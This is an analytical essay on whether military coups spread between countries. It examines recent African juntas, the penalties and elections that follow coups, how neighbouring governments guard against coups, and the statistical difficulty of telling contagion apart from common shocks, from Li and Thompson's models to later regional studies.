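An observant officer would learn from these cases that coups can bring penalties. The sanctions on Mali were severe while they lasted, and American restrictions on Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger remain in force. He would also learn that the penalties depend on where his country is and who needs it, and that no African junta in this wave has given up power because of them.

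### Elections that coup leaders win

Chad's Déby won his election in May 2024 with 61 percent of the vote, and Gabon's Oligui Nguema took more than 90 percent in April 2025. Thurston writes in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?* that an officer who wanted to keep power for as long as possible would find this model, taking power and then winning an election, the most appealing. It wins acceptance abroad and settles questions at home about how long the ruler will stay. Guinea's Doumbouya also won an election in December 2025. ECOWAS and the African Union lifted their sanctions on Guinea, and Washington publicly congratulated him.

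The African Union's rules forbid all three candidacies, but enforcing the ban would mean refusing to recognise a president whom voters had, at least officially, chosen. American law has a similar loophole. The test in Section 7008 is whether an elected government has taken office, and a coup leader can meet it by winning an election he controls. Index on Censorship reports that Gabon's junta had appointed two-thirds of parliament and all nine judges of the constitutional court before the vote. The new constitution allowed soldiers to run and set presidential terms at seven years.

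Stricter rules might not have made these men leave. A coup leader who expects prison or death after stepping down has a strong reason to stay, and the Council on Foreign Relations suggests offering immunity or exile. It also admits that a comfortable exit makes the next coup less risky for those who attempt it.

### How long juntas stay

Soldiers who seize power in Africa now hold it longer than they did before 2021. In The African Mirror's *Gabon's coup leaders have changed the constitution to entrench their power*, Powell and Ben Hammou counted the days from each African coup until the armed forces, as an institution or through an individual soldier, handed power to a civilian. For the 17 coups from 2002 to 2020, the median was 22 days, and 11 handovers came within 40 days. For the eight coups from 2021 to 2023, the median had passed 1,000 days when they wrote in late 2024, and it was still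 rising because no handover had taken place.

These figures depend on several choices. They include coups that Powell and Thyne's dataset leaves out or counts as failures, such as São Tomé and Príncipe in 2003, where foreign pressure quickly reversed the takeover. Such cases shorten the earlier median, but they don't explain the contrast. Without the three shortest spells, 8 of the remaining 14 still ended within 40 days.

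The later median depends on how one counts Burkina Faso, where Traoré overthrew Damiba after eight months. Based on the dates of the eight coups and a cut-off in late November 2024, the median is about 1,080 days if the army's rule in Burkina Faso counts as unbroken since January 2022, and about 960 days if Damiba's spell counts as ending when he fell. Either figure is more than 40 times the earlier median.

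A more serious problem is deciding what counts as leaving power. Zimbabwe's army counts as having left quickly because it handed power to a reliable ally. Mali's first coup counts as 39 days of military rule, although Goïta became vice president and took over eight months later. Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, acknowledges that soldiers often kept their influence or came back. He regards even a token handover as significant because it suggests that the soldiers felt some pressure to appear to give up power.

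There is also evidence that some of the earlier exits were genuine. In data that Powell compiled with Mwita Chacha, up to half of the countries that had coups between 1990 and 2017 could be described as democracies within three years. *Military coups in Africa*, published in The Conversation, describes a separate study of 32 post-coup situations from 1989 to 2017, which found that juntas withdrew from executive power in half of them. Juntas stayed on in the other half, so entrenched military rule is not new, but none of the recent African juntas has left.

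Coup leaders still commonly promise to leave power. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) overstate the change when they write, in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, that coup-makers no longer bother to make such promises. Damiba promised to hold elections in 2024. Traoré promised civilian rule by July of that year and then gave himself five more years.

The long survival of earlier juntas can't explain the start of the wave. When officers seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, Chad's junta had ruled for nine months and Goïta had been Mali's president for eight. Nobody could yet have known that these governments would last for years. By the time of the coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, plotters had plenty of examples of juntas that had lasted.

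### Public support

Popularity is another reward that officers elsewhere can see. In Benin, support for army rule has roughly tripled, according to Afrobarometer. Across 39 African countries surveyed between 2021 and 2023, 66 percent of people rejected military rule, according to Yekple and Mitkov. Yet 54 percent, and 58 percent of those aged 18 to 25, said that the army could legitimately take control when elected leaders abuse their power.

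These answers are compatible if people want soldiers to remove a bad president and then return to barracks. Pollsters have more recently asked about this directly, and in the 22 countries for which Yekple and Mitkov had data, a large majority of those who supported military intervention also wanted the army to hand power to an elected civilian government.

Plotters could take encouragement from surveys that show public support for military intervention. In Madagascar in 2024, over 60 percent of people thought it acceptable for the army to remove leaders who abused their power, and the army removed the president the following year. But the surveys cannot show whether foreign juntas made coups more acceptable. People had a more immediate reason to accept coups when their own presidents, such as Guinea's Condé, rewrote constitutions to stay in office.

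### Insurance among juntas

The trade embargo on Mali failed partly because another military government refused to apply it. After the Niger coup, the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso pledged to support the new one, and in September 2023 the three made this kind of help more formal by signing a security pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. In January 2024 they announced that they would leave ECOWAS, and they have since left.

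The arrangement gives each junta some protection against sanctions and invasion. All three countries are landlocked and depend on their neighbours for trade, so an embargo on one is much weaker if the other two keep their borders open. An army invading Niger would also have had to prepare for a response from Mali and Burkina Faso. After leaving ECOWAS, the juntas no longer had to worry about being suspended from it or about its demands for election dates.

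An officer in Niger could therefore expect more help in 2023 than before the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso. If that expectation made him more willing to act, it was contagion. The pact came seven weeks after Niger's coup and so cannot have prompted it, but Guinea had already shown that one junta might help another when it refused to enforce the embargo on Mali.

The alliance's protection is less useful to plotters elsewhere, who would have to seize power first and then persuade the alliance to support them. It also doesn't protect a junta from its own army, as when soldiers in Niger attacked their own rulers in August 2026.

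### Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

The two most recent successful coups have met with little resistance from abroad. According to Ben Hammou and Powell, regional governments at first condemned Madagascar's Randrianirina, but the Southern African Development Community, the country's regional bloc, later accepted him. They thought foreign attention in Guinea-Bissau had focused more on President Embaló's alleged part in his own overthrow than on the army's seizure of power.

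ECOWAS asked Guinea-Bissau's junta for a transition timetable. The junta flatly refused, then changed its mind, and after a constitutional referendum on 30 August 2026 it settled on elections that December, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026). A decree issued on the anniversary of the coup postponed the elections to 2028. The decree said that the country lacked the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote, ABC News reports.

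The three leading civilian politicians are in exile, and the junta has not begun negotiations with them. The charter bars the transition's leaders from standing in the next elections, which is stricter than what happened in Chad, Gabon or Guinea. But allAfrica's analyst suspects that another postponement may follow this one, which could give the junta the equivalent of a full five-year term. Officers in the region will next be watching how ECOWAS responds to the current postponement.

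### Do penalties deter coups?

Singh writes that statistical analysis has linked the threat of international sanctions to the fall in coups after the Cold War, especially when the criticism comes from a major power, a trading partner or an ally. He gives no figure for the size of the effect. One of the two studies he cites, by Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel, covers efforts to combat coups in Africa from 1950 to 2014. The other, by Clayton Thyne and colleagues, looks at how domestic and foreign reactions affect how long governments survive after a coup. A government's early fall may discourage other plotters, but survival times alone can't show whether it did.

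The raw numbers are consistent with a deterrent effect. Singh counts nine coup attempts a year worldwide during the Cold War and 3.7 a year in the following three decades. In Africa, the Colpus figures stayed near their Cold War level through the 1990s, even though Western governments were already condemning most coups. They dropped sharply only in the 2000s, after the Lomé Declaration. This timing fits the idea that African rules mattered more than Western disapproval, but it is a before-and-after comparison on one continent, and other changes around 2000 could have contributed.

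Asia does not fit the deterrence argument well. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations refuses to penalise members for coups, and it did not criticise the coup-makers in Thailand in 2014 or Myanmar in 2021. The Gulf states' regional body also puts sovereignty first. Yet Singh notes that Asia and the Middle East now go for years without a coup attempt. Western pressure may have helped, but something other than regional penalties must explain much of the decline in coup attempts.

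Comparing punished and unpunished juntas is difficult because governments choose whom to punish. Singh expects the West to keep sanctioning countries it considers unimportant, such as Fiji, and to spare Egypt and Pakistan. If coups are then more common near the sanctioned countries, the difference may reflect those regions more than the sanctions. The comparison also omits threats that fully succeed, because they leave no coup to record.

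Even the effect of punishment on the country itself is unclear. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* describes three possible effects of condemning the 2013 coup in Egypt, where American aid continued and democracy collapsed. Condemnation might have saved democracy, damaged it further, or made no difference because Egypt was such an important state.

The recent wave offers little support for the simple claim that punishing one coup deters the next, though it is only a rough test. ECOWAS imposed its harshest sanctions on Mali on 9 January 2022, but they did not stop officers in neighbouring Burkina Faso, another member, from seizing power 15 days later. The officers might have reasoned that ECOWAS was punishing Goïta more for delaying elections than for his coup, or their plans may already have been too far advanced.

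The two-year lull after Gabon's coup is also hard to reconcile with the theory that impunity encourages plotters, since ECOWAS had failed to restore Bazoum and coup leaders were winning elections. Precautions by threatened governments could explain the lull, as Ben Hammou and Powell would argue. But the theory becomes difficult to test if more coups count as evidence for it and fewer coups count as evidence that governments took precautions.

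### When impunity is contagious

Weak penalties can raise the risk of coups without any contagion, because they are a common shock that affects many countries at once. Singh rejects contagion but agrees that the norm against coups has eroded. He blames inconsistent enforcement and the rise of patrons who never accepted the norm. After Egypt's coup in 2013, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pledged the country $12 billion within a week. The Emirates offered Sudan's military government $6 billion in investment after the coup of 2021. Chinese aid to Fiji rose from $23 million to $161 million after its 2006 coup. Rivalry between the great powers also makes Western governments reluctant to lose a partner by punishing it.

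Contagion requires officers to have learned from the fate of a particular junta. Powell and Ben Hammou suggested in Good Authority that Burhan may have had Egypt in mind when he derailed Sudan's transition in 2021. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed Egypt's elected president, suffered no meaningful consequences, and the US secretary of state spoke of him "restoring democracy". The link to Egypt is an informed guess, and no testimony from Burhan supports it.

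A coup can also weaken the organisations that are supposed to punish the next one. Singh thought that ECOWAS, after its failure in Mali, would probably not attempt such harsh sanctions again, and he pointed to its mild response to the coups in Guinea and Burkina Faso. If he was right, Mali's junta had lowered the penalties for plotters elsewhere in the bloc by resisting, which would be contagion even if no plotter had studied Mali. But after the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS again imposed strict sanctions and also threatened war. It was more willing to punish a coup than Singh had expected, but it could no longer make a junta give way.

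Contagion and common shocks are often hard to separate. Russia's readiness to sell protection to African governments is a common shock. But the Wagner Group, a mercenary company linked to the Kremlin, began arriving in Mali at the end of 2021 because a junta there had invited it. Other officers could then see that a military government could replace French troops with Russian ones.

The norm against coups was also eroding well before the wave began. The political scientist Oisín Tansey published an article called *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* in January 2017, more than three years before soldiers from the Kati camp carried out the wave's first coup, in Mali. The recent juntas therefore probably didn't start the decline, though they may well have sped it up. The decline also doesn't explain the timing of the coups, because it had been under way for years and gave officers no obvious reason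 to act in 2021 in particular.

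## How neighbouring governments guard against a spreading coup

A coup that encourages plotters in a neighbouring country alerts its president just as quickly. In their Foreign Policy Research Institute article, Jonathan Powell, Chris Faulkner and Jaclyn Johnson compare coups to rabies. People can in theory catch rabies from each other, but the only documented cases are a few from infected organ transplants, because everybody recognises the danger and takes care. The article suggests that coups may also be contagious but seldom spread because governments contain them.

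Rulers have reason to guard against losing power. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2015), in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, quote figures for West African leaders between 1960 and 2004. Of the 73 leaders that the percentages imply, 14 died violently, 17 went into exile and 21 faced arrest when they lost power or afterwards.

### Reshuffles, pay rises and arrests

Within a day of the coup that removed Ali Bongo in Gabon in August 2023, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon announced a major reshuffle of senior defence officials. On the day of the coup, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, accepted the retirement of 12 generals, 89 commissioned officers, 86 non-commissioned officers and hundreds of soldiers on contract. After Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, many people thought Uganda's Yoweri Museveni might be next, and he quickly announced a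 pay rise for his soldiers.

A reshuffle separates officers who have learned to trust each other and lets the ruler put his own men in charge of important units, which lowers a plotter's chance of success. A pay rise increases the value of doing nothing, which the plotter's formula set at zero, so soldiers need to gain more from a coup to join one.

Biya's reshuffle is the most convincing of these reactions. Cameroon borders Gabon, and Biya, like the Bongo family, had held power for decades. Rwanda's retirements are much weaker evidence. Rwanda is far from Gabon, a list of nearly 200 officers and NCOs takes time to prepare, and Kagame had appointed a new defence minister and army chief a few months earlier, so he may have been finishing a reorganisation. The Ugandan pay rise may also have been planned before Mugabe fell.

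Coincidences like these are not very hard to find. Suppose each of the other 53 African governments announces one big change in its armed forces a year, on a random day. The chance that at least two of them do so on the day of a given coup or the day after is about 3.5 percent. If each makes two announcements a year, the chance is about 12 percent. Anyone looking for reactions to Gabon's coup would also have counted a pay rise or a round of arrests, so the chance of finding two apparent reactions was higher than that.

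Arrests make a better test, because researchers can count them across many countries and years. Curtis Bell and Powell did this in *Will Turkey's coup attempt prompt others nearby?* (2016), published by Good Authority shortly after Turkey's failed coup of July 2016. They found that governments make more coup-related arrests when neighbouring countries have had recent coup attempts, according to a later Good Authority summary. The University of Central Florida's *Commentary on Turkey's Coup* reports that they thought other leaders were more likely to pre-empt a coup after seeing Turkey's than other armies were to copy it.

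Their article opens with a warning that people are quick to see contagion. Two days after the Turkish coup attempt, armed dissidents in Armenia seized a police headquarters, took hostages and demanded the president's resignation. Observers quickly called it a coup in progress, although there was no evidence of a wider conspiracy and the hostage-takers never seriously threatened the government.

The rise in arrests is good evidence that governments react to coups nearby, but it doesn't show whether there are more plotters or the police are looking harder. Some rulers also use a foreign coup as a pretext for arrests. After Egypt's 1952 coup, for example, Jordan's monarchy arrested people on plotting charges that may have been invented.

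### Help from outside

Some governments rely on foreign soldiers for protection. After French troops restored Gabon's president in 1964, the prospect of another intervention reportedly deterred plotters there and in other former French colonies, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Such a guarantee lowers plotters' chances of success in every country it covers. If officers stop believing in it, the risk of a coup rises in all of those countries at once, which would be a common shock. France did not intervene when soldiers overthrew Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, in 2023.

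In two recent cases, outside forces helped a government survive. The attempt in Benin on 7 December 2025 came 11 days after the coup in Guinea-Bissau. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (2026) describes gunfire in several districts of Cotonou, the largest city, before soldiers announced on state television that a "Military Committee for Refoundation" under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri had taken over. The interior minister then said on television that the coup had failed, while loyal troops regained control with air support from Nigeria. The authorities have since arrested about 80 people, but Tigri was still at large a year later.

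If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, the order of these events mattered. Undecided soldiers heard the minister's announcement soon after Tigri's, and Nigeria's intervention gave them another reason to believe the minister. But La Nouvelle Tribune gives most of the credit to Benin's own loyal forces, which might have won without Nigeria's help.

Outside help probably made more difference in Niger, where it rescued a ruling junta. Around midnight on 28 August 2026, soldiers mutinied at Niamey's main airport, which houses a military air base, and others fought near the presidential palace. The mutineers at the airport took fellow soldiers hostage and held out at the base for hours. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, they outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them. Then Africa Corps, a force linked to Russia's defence ministry, intervened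 on the ground and from the air. It has only 200 to 300 personnel in the country, but its headquarters is at the same airport.

Russia's ambassador said that Niger had asked for help and that the Russians were largely responsible for defeating the mutineers. He has an interest in saying so, since Russia offers protection to other African rulers. But several analysts also told the Associated Press that the mutineers held the base until Africa Corps joined the fight.

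Nigeria and Russia were helping a government that was still in office. In 2023 ECOWAS would have had to remove a junta that already controlled Niamey, and it never carried out its threat to do so. An officer in the region could reasonably conclude that the first few hours of a coup are now more dangerous than they used to be, but that foreign governments will probably still leave him alone if he gets through them.

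Foreign troops do not address the grievances behind a mutiny. Ben Hammou notes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the men involved in Niger's mutiny reportedly included junior officers and frontline soldiers from the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. In 2025, soldiers at another garrison that was short of supplies detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. These grievances came from the war at home, so the mutiny is poor evidence that coups spread, even though two of Niger's neighbours are also under military rule.

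### Dividing the army

A ruler who wants protection that lasts can divide armed force among rival organisations, so that no single commander can easily take the capital. Researchers measure this counterbalancing with the effective number of military organisations:

effective number = 1 / (sum of each organisation's squared share of the troops)

The measure counts only forces able to fight on the ground, including paramilitaries. A country with a single army scores 1. If a separate guard has 10 percent of the troops, the score is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.22. A country with two equal forces scores 2.

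Böhmelt and colleagues asked whether rulers copy one another's counterbalancing. Too little makes a coup more likely, but too much weakens the army against foreign enemies and may raise the risk of civil war. They argue that a ruler can't safely find the right level by trial and error, because a mistake could get him killed, so he looks at what other rulers in similar danger have done.

They tested two ideas about whom rulers regard as similar. One was that non-democracies copy other non-democracies. The other was that countries with a history of coup attempts copy each other, especially if their latest attempts happened at about the same time. Their data cover 145 countries from 1976 to 2005. Leaving out the control variables, the model is:

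this year's number = φ × last year's number + ρ × peers' average last year

The estimate of φ is about 0.74, so most of a country's counterbalancing carries over from one year to the next. For countries with a shared history of coup attempts, the estimate of ρ is 0.010, so if the average among a country's peers rises by one organisation, its own number rises by 0.01 the following year. Because the number carries over, the effect builds up to 0.010/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.04, in the long run. If only failed attempts count towards the shared history, the effect is 0.018 in the following year and 0.07 in the long run. The effect among non-democracies is close to zero, and it is no longer statistically significant once the model also includes coup history.

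These effects are small. For a country with a single army, an increase of 0.04 means moving about 2 percent of the troops into a separate force. Governments also may not be copying one another. The model accounts for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events in each year, but if countries with similar coup histories faced the same new threat, each might divide its army in response without copying the others, and the results would look much the same.

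Miller, Joseph and Ohl also tested whether governments react to coups in their region, which is different from copying another ruler's guard. The same study found no sign that coups are contagious. They estimate that if an additional 10 percent of the countries in a region have coups each year, the effective number of military organisations in the remaining countries rises by 0.098, about a sixth of a standard deviation. For a country with 10 percent of its troops in a separate guard, that rise would mean increasing the share to about 14 percent. The pattern is clearest when they count coups over the previous five years.

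The nine coups of 2020 to 2023 amount to about 4 percent of Africa's 54 countries a year, well short of an extra 10 percent, and by this estimate would raise the number by only about 0.04. Still, the estimate is the best statistical evidence that rulers reorganise their armies because of coups elsewhere.

It is less clear that these changes protect them. Miller and his co-authors found that countries with more military organisations did not have fewer coup attempts or fewer successful coups. This may be partly because the officers of a strong guard can easily reach the ruler who created it. In Niger the presidential guard removed Bazoum in 2023, and three years later it fought to save Tchiani, its former commander. But the comparison could also miss a real benefit, because the rulers in most danger have the most reason to divide their armies and might have faced even more coups if they hadn't.

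### How opposite reactions can hide each other

If a foreign coup encourages plotters but also puts rulers on their guard, the number of coup attempts may hardly change. The invented figures below illustrate this with rates per 100 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Situation | Plots | Share that reach an attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent coup nearby | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
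| Coup nearby, rulers do nothing | 14 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Coup nearby, rulers take precautions | 14 | 36% | 5.0 |
| Coup nearby, rulers take stronger precautions | 14 | 25% | 3.5 |

The foreign coup produced four extra plots, but a researcher who had only the last column, and only for countries whose rulers took precautions, would see five attempts with or without it and conclude that it had no effect. With the stronger precautions, foreign coups would even seem to reduce the number of attempts in neighbouring countries.

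Whether this counts as contagion depends partly on the definition. The foreign coup raised the likelihood of plots but not of attempts, so coups themselves did not spread. But if a president read that coups aren't contagious and dropped his precautions, attempts would rise from five to seven.

The argument is weak because it requires the two effects to be almost equal. If the share of plots reaching an attempt fell only to 45 percent, there would be 6.3 attempts, and a large enough study should detect the difference. There is some reason to expect a rough balance, since rulers take more precautions when they feel more threatened. But precautions are expensive and can weaken the army, so a ruler would normally stop before removing all of the extra danger. For the effects to cancel out on average, some rulers would have to overreact, as Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán suspect Latin American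 governments did.

Miller and his co-authors tested whether counterbalancing was hiding contagion. If it was, contagion should have appeared in countries that had not changed their number of military organisations in the previous two years. They reran their main models on those countries alone and got essentially the same results, so counterbalancing probably doesn't explain why they found no contagion.

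The check covers only one precaution, changing the number of military organisations, which is slow. A president can arrest a colonel or raise army pay within days, so a country recorded as unchanged might have done both. Ecuador's government responded to the 2009 coup in Honduras by organising civilian groups to resist a similar one, which wouldn't have affected the measure either. Miller and his co-authors suggest that researchers catalogue these other responses.

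In their conference paper *The Spatial Dependence of Coups*, Beardsley and Koga use a design better suited to the problem. They treat coup-proofing and coup attempts as outcomes that influence each other, and let both depend on attempts in neighbouring countries and on how those attempts ended. They estimate the two together, which helps when something unmeasured, such as a political crisis, affects both. In the abstract, they report that governments and challengers each respond to coups in neighbouring countries. They call these results initial and give no figures there, so the abstract provides a reason to take the idea seriously but doesn't show how large either response is. Even this design leaves out plots that the police stop before they become attempts.

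### Counting the plots that fail

Counting coup plots would be the direct way to test for hidden contagion. Powell and Thyne's dataset excludes plots, and although the Cline Center's includes them, most of what outsiders know about a plot comes from the government that claims to have stopped it.

Events in Equatorial Guinea, which borders Gabon, show how unreliable such claims can be. On 4 September 2026 the French magazine *Jeune Afrique* reported that the authorities had foiled a coup that summer. According to allAfrica's *Guinée Equatoriale* (2026), which summarises the report, Russian intelligence had warned them about a container of weapons on its way to the port of Bata. The authorities accused the military chief of CORED, an opposition coalition based mostly in exile, and arrested many of his associates. CORED's leaders said that the government had invented the plot.

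The government of Equatorial Guinea then also denied the report of a coup attempt. In its communiqué, *El Gobierno de la República de Guinea Ecuatorial rechaza categóricamente las informaciones* (2026), it complained that the report lacked proof and demanded a correction. But on 21 September the chief prosecutor declared CORED a terrorist group and offered up to €1.5 million for its leader's return. He alleged that the coalition, after failing to carry out a coup in 2017, had moved to a "plan B" of seeking jihadists' help to kill the president, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Equatoriale* (2026) of 22 September.

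There may have been a plot, but this evidence is too weak for a researcher to code one responsibly. The government had a motive to deny a plot, because a coup attempt makes the country look unstable, and a motive to accuse CORED of one, because the accusation discredits its opponents. Benin's 2024 announcement of a foiled plot was less contradictory but also hard to assess. OkayAfrica's *Benin Says it Has Thwarted a Planned Coup* said the full truth was unlikely ever to emerge.

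False announcements would particularly distort a study of contagion, because rulers have a better excuse for them just after a foreign coup. If the real number of plots in the example stayed at 10 after a nearby coup and governments invented four more, the record would show 14 plots and five attempts. It would show the same if the foreign coup had inspired four real plots and the police had stopped them. Counting arrests, as Bell and Powell did, can't distinguish between these cases. Greater vigilance causes a similar problem, because a government that looks harder will find plots it would otherwise have missed.

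A useful dataset would need evidence from outside the government for each plot, such as weapons that independent observers had seen or consistent accounts from several participants. It would have to include plots that officers abandoned because they got a pay rise or a new posting, since coup-proofing worked in those cases without leading to arrests. It would also need each plot's start date, because a foreign coup cannot have inspired a plot already under way, though it may have persuaded the plotters to go ahead. Some of the officers Singh interviewed had been considering a coup for years before they acted. The best sources are probably the security files of fallen governments and interviews with retired officers who no longer fear prosecution, so reliable figures for the plots of the 2020s may be decades away.

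## Why coups that cluster can look contagious, and what the early studies found

There are no reliable counts of plots, so researchers have looked for contagion in the record of coups and coup attempts. The obvious method is to check whether coups are more common in the year after a nearby coup. They usually are, but that would be true even if no coup had ever influenced another.

This difficulty is called Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had copied each other, because he worried that copied customs could be mistaken for independent evidence. Researchers who study coups usually risk the reverse error, mistaking the effects of a shared cause for copying.

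### Independent coups that follow one another

Coups can look contagious even when none causes another. Suppose there are two regions of 20 countries each, and coups occur independently. Each country has a 10 percent chance of a coup each year in one region and a 1 percent chance in the other. The chance that at least one of the other 19 countries in a region has a coup in a given year is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86 percent, in the coup-prone region and 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or 17 percent, in the quiet one. So 86 percent of the coups in the coup-prone region come in the year after a coup in another country there.

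Now suppose that a researcher has a century of data on both regions and puts it all together. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Coup elsewhere in the region the year before | No coup elsewhere the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Coup-prone region | 173 coups in 1,730 country-years (10%) | 27 coups in 270 country-years (10%) |
| Quiet region | 3 coups in 348 country-years (1%) | 17 coups in 1,652 country-years (1%) |
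| Both regions | 176 coups in 2,078 country-years (8.5%) | 44 coups in 1,922 country-years (2.3%) |

In the combined figures, a coup elsewhere seems to make a coup nearly four times as likely, but within each region it makes no difference. The apparent effect arises because a country with a recent coup nearby is probably in the coup-prone region.

Comparing countries only with others in their own region would solve the problem in this example, but not if a region's risk changes over time. Suppose the two rows described a single region, first in a turbulent century and then in a calm one. The totals would be the same, and the researcher would again see contagion that wasn't there. The risk in Africa changed by about this much between the 1960s and 2018.

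A recent coup can be a useful warning of others whether or not coups are contagious, because it is a sign of a dangerous place or period. The forecaster Jay Ulfelder included regional and global coup activity in his predictions.

### Li and Thompson's three models

Samuel Huntington suggested in 1962 that a successful coup in one country inspires similar groups elsewhere to try the same. Li and Thompson (1975) published the first worldwide test in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*. They counted successful and failed military coups from 1946 to 1970, both worldwide and in several regions, and compared the counts with three statistical models.

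The Poisson model assumes that coups occur independently and at a constant rate. If a region averages λ coups a year, the chance of exactly k coups in one year is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If coups occur independently and at a constant average rate, the variance of the number per year equals its mean. If coups set off other coups, there should be more years with none and more years with many, so the variance should be larger than the mean.

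The "contagious Poisson" allows for this. In its standard form, the rate starts at a and rises by b with every coup:

rate after k coups = a + bk

If b is zero, this is the ordinary Poisson model. If the counts fit better with b above zero, they are consistent with contagion.

The lagged model, which Li and Thompson call Gaussian or Markovian, relates each year's count to the one before:

this year's coups = c + d × last year's coups + error

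A positive d means that busy years tend to follow busy years.

Li and Thompson concluded from these models that earlier coups affected the probability of later coups elsewhere. They called the evidence for regional contagion "systematic if not overwhelming", and it varied by region and period. They also suggested, more speculatively, that news travelling through regional and global communication networks had reinforced coup behaviour.

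### Why the counts can't settle it

Even if no coup affects any other, the risk can differ from year to year because of wars, bad harvests or changes in foreign support. If the yearly rates then follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The contagious Poisson produces the same distribution. King (1989) therefore warns in *Variance Specification in Event Count Models* that where both processes are plausible, counts alone cannot distinguish them.

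For example, a region might average four coups a year with a variance of eight. Contagion could produce this pattern if the region started each year with a rate of 2.77 coups a year and each coup added 0.69 to that rate. Changing risk could also produce it if the rate stayed constant within each year but varied between years around an average of four, with a standard deviation of two. The table gives the share of years with each number of coups.

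| Coups in a year | Constant risk | Each coup raises the risk | Risk varies between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 to 3 | 41.5% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| 4 to 7 | 51.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 8 or more | 5.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

A thousand years of such totals would rule out a constant risk, but would not help anyone choose between the other two explanations.

In *Riot Contagion in Latin America, 1949-1963*, Rodger Govea and Gerald West (1981) used the same method on riots. They compared the number of riots in each of 14 republics with the two Poisson models and found evidence of contagion in six. But rising and falling political tension within a country could have produced the same counts without contagion.

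The lagged model has a similar weakness. If a region averages eight coups a year for one decade and two a year for the next, the counts in consecutive years will have a correlation of roughly 0.6, even if every coup is independent. Li and Thompson acknowledged that their models could not separate contagion from changes in risk over time. Their models also had no control variables, which was a particular problem between 1946 and 1970, when dozens of colonies became independent. The growing number of countries would have raised the yearly count even if the risk in each country had stayed the same.

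Regional totals also mix coups in different countries with repeated coups in the same one. Wells (1974), in *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice*, counted 27 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s, in just 13 countries. Dahomey, now Benin, had five. If one coup in Dahomey led to another there, years with many coups would follow one another in the regional count even if no coup had spread to another country.

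### Studies of Africa and Latin America

Some researchers studied a single region, which at least avoids the problem of comparing a coup-prone region with a quiet one. The results for Latin America were mixed from the start. In *Toward Explaining Military Intervention in Latin American Politics* (1967), Robert Putnam found no evidence of contagion. In 1970, Manus Midlarsky found some, but only in particular periods.

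David Huff and James Lutz reported in 1974 that 38 percent of African countries' first coup attempts came in the year after a coup in a neighbouring country. Their study was mainly descriptive, and the figure means little unless we know how often neighbours had coups anyway. Africa averaged about four attempts a year in the 1960s and had roughly 36 independent countries, so the yearly risk in each was about 11 percent. Even without contagion, the chance that at least one of a country's four neighbours, if it had that many, had an attempt in the previous year would be 37 percent (1 − 0.89⁴). If Huff and Lutz counted only successful coups next door, which were about half as common, that chance would be only about 20 percent, and their figure would be harder to dismiss as coincidence.

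Wells accepted that there was some evidence for contagion in Africa. He cited an earlier writer who had identified two waves of military intervention, one lasting 14 months from December 1962 and another from November 1965 to February 1966. But he objected that the theory could not predict where a wave would start or which countries would follow. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the theory is incomplete.

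He then tried to explain why some countries had more coups than others, using social, economic and military variables. Together they accounted for 56 percent of the variation. He used about 14 variables for only 31 countries, though, and 14 columns of random numbers would on average account for nearly half. His regression also can't show whether coups were contagious, because it compares each country's coup activity over the whole decade and ignores the order in which the coups took place.

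Two later studies of Africa, by Lutz in 1989 and Tormod Lunde in 1991, took more account of conditions in each country and found that coups spread. Lunde examined coups from 1955 to 1985 and found that a country was more likely to have one if its neighbours had recently had one. Neither study controlled for the calendar period. Lunde did include the time since independence, which is a fairly close substitute because so many African colonies became independent around 1960. But it can capture only a gradual change in risk, not a single year of unusually high risk.

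Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014) found the opposite in Latin America, using a much longer record. In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, they studied 18 countries from 1900 to 2006 and found that coups elsewhere in the region made a coup less likely. They controlled for broad economic eras, an early liberal one and a later one of state-led industrialisation. Many common shocks could still occur within such long periods, and these normally make coups look contagious, yet the estimate was negative. They suspected that governments had taken precautions after coups nearby.

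Another possibility is that presidents' opponents changed their methods. Pérez-Liñán and Polga-Hecimovich, in *Explaining military coups and impeachments in Latin America*, argue that recessions and protests explain why presidents fall, while the regional environment helps determine whether they fall to a coup or a legal procedure. If so, coups could become less common because opponents had turned to impeachment, even though presidents were no safer.

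### Results with and without a control for time

Few other studies of what causes coups have looked at coups abroad. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) indexed 42 statistical studies and listed only two that had used its measure of coups elsewhere in the region. That fits the complaint by Powell and his co-authors at the Foreign Policy Research Institute that people invoke coup contagion far more often than they test it. Another of the 42 studies, by Taeko Hiroi and Sawa Omori (2014), controlled for the Cold War and found no clear effect from the number of coups worldwide.

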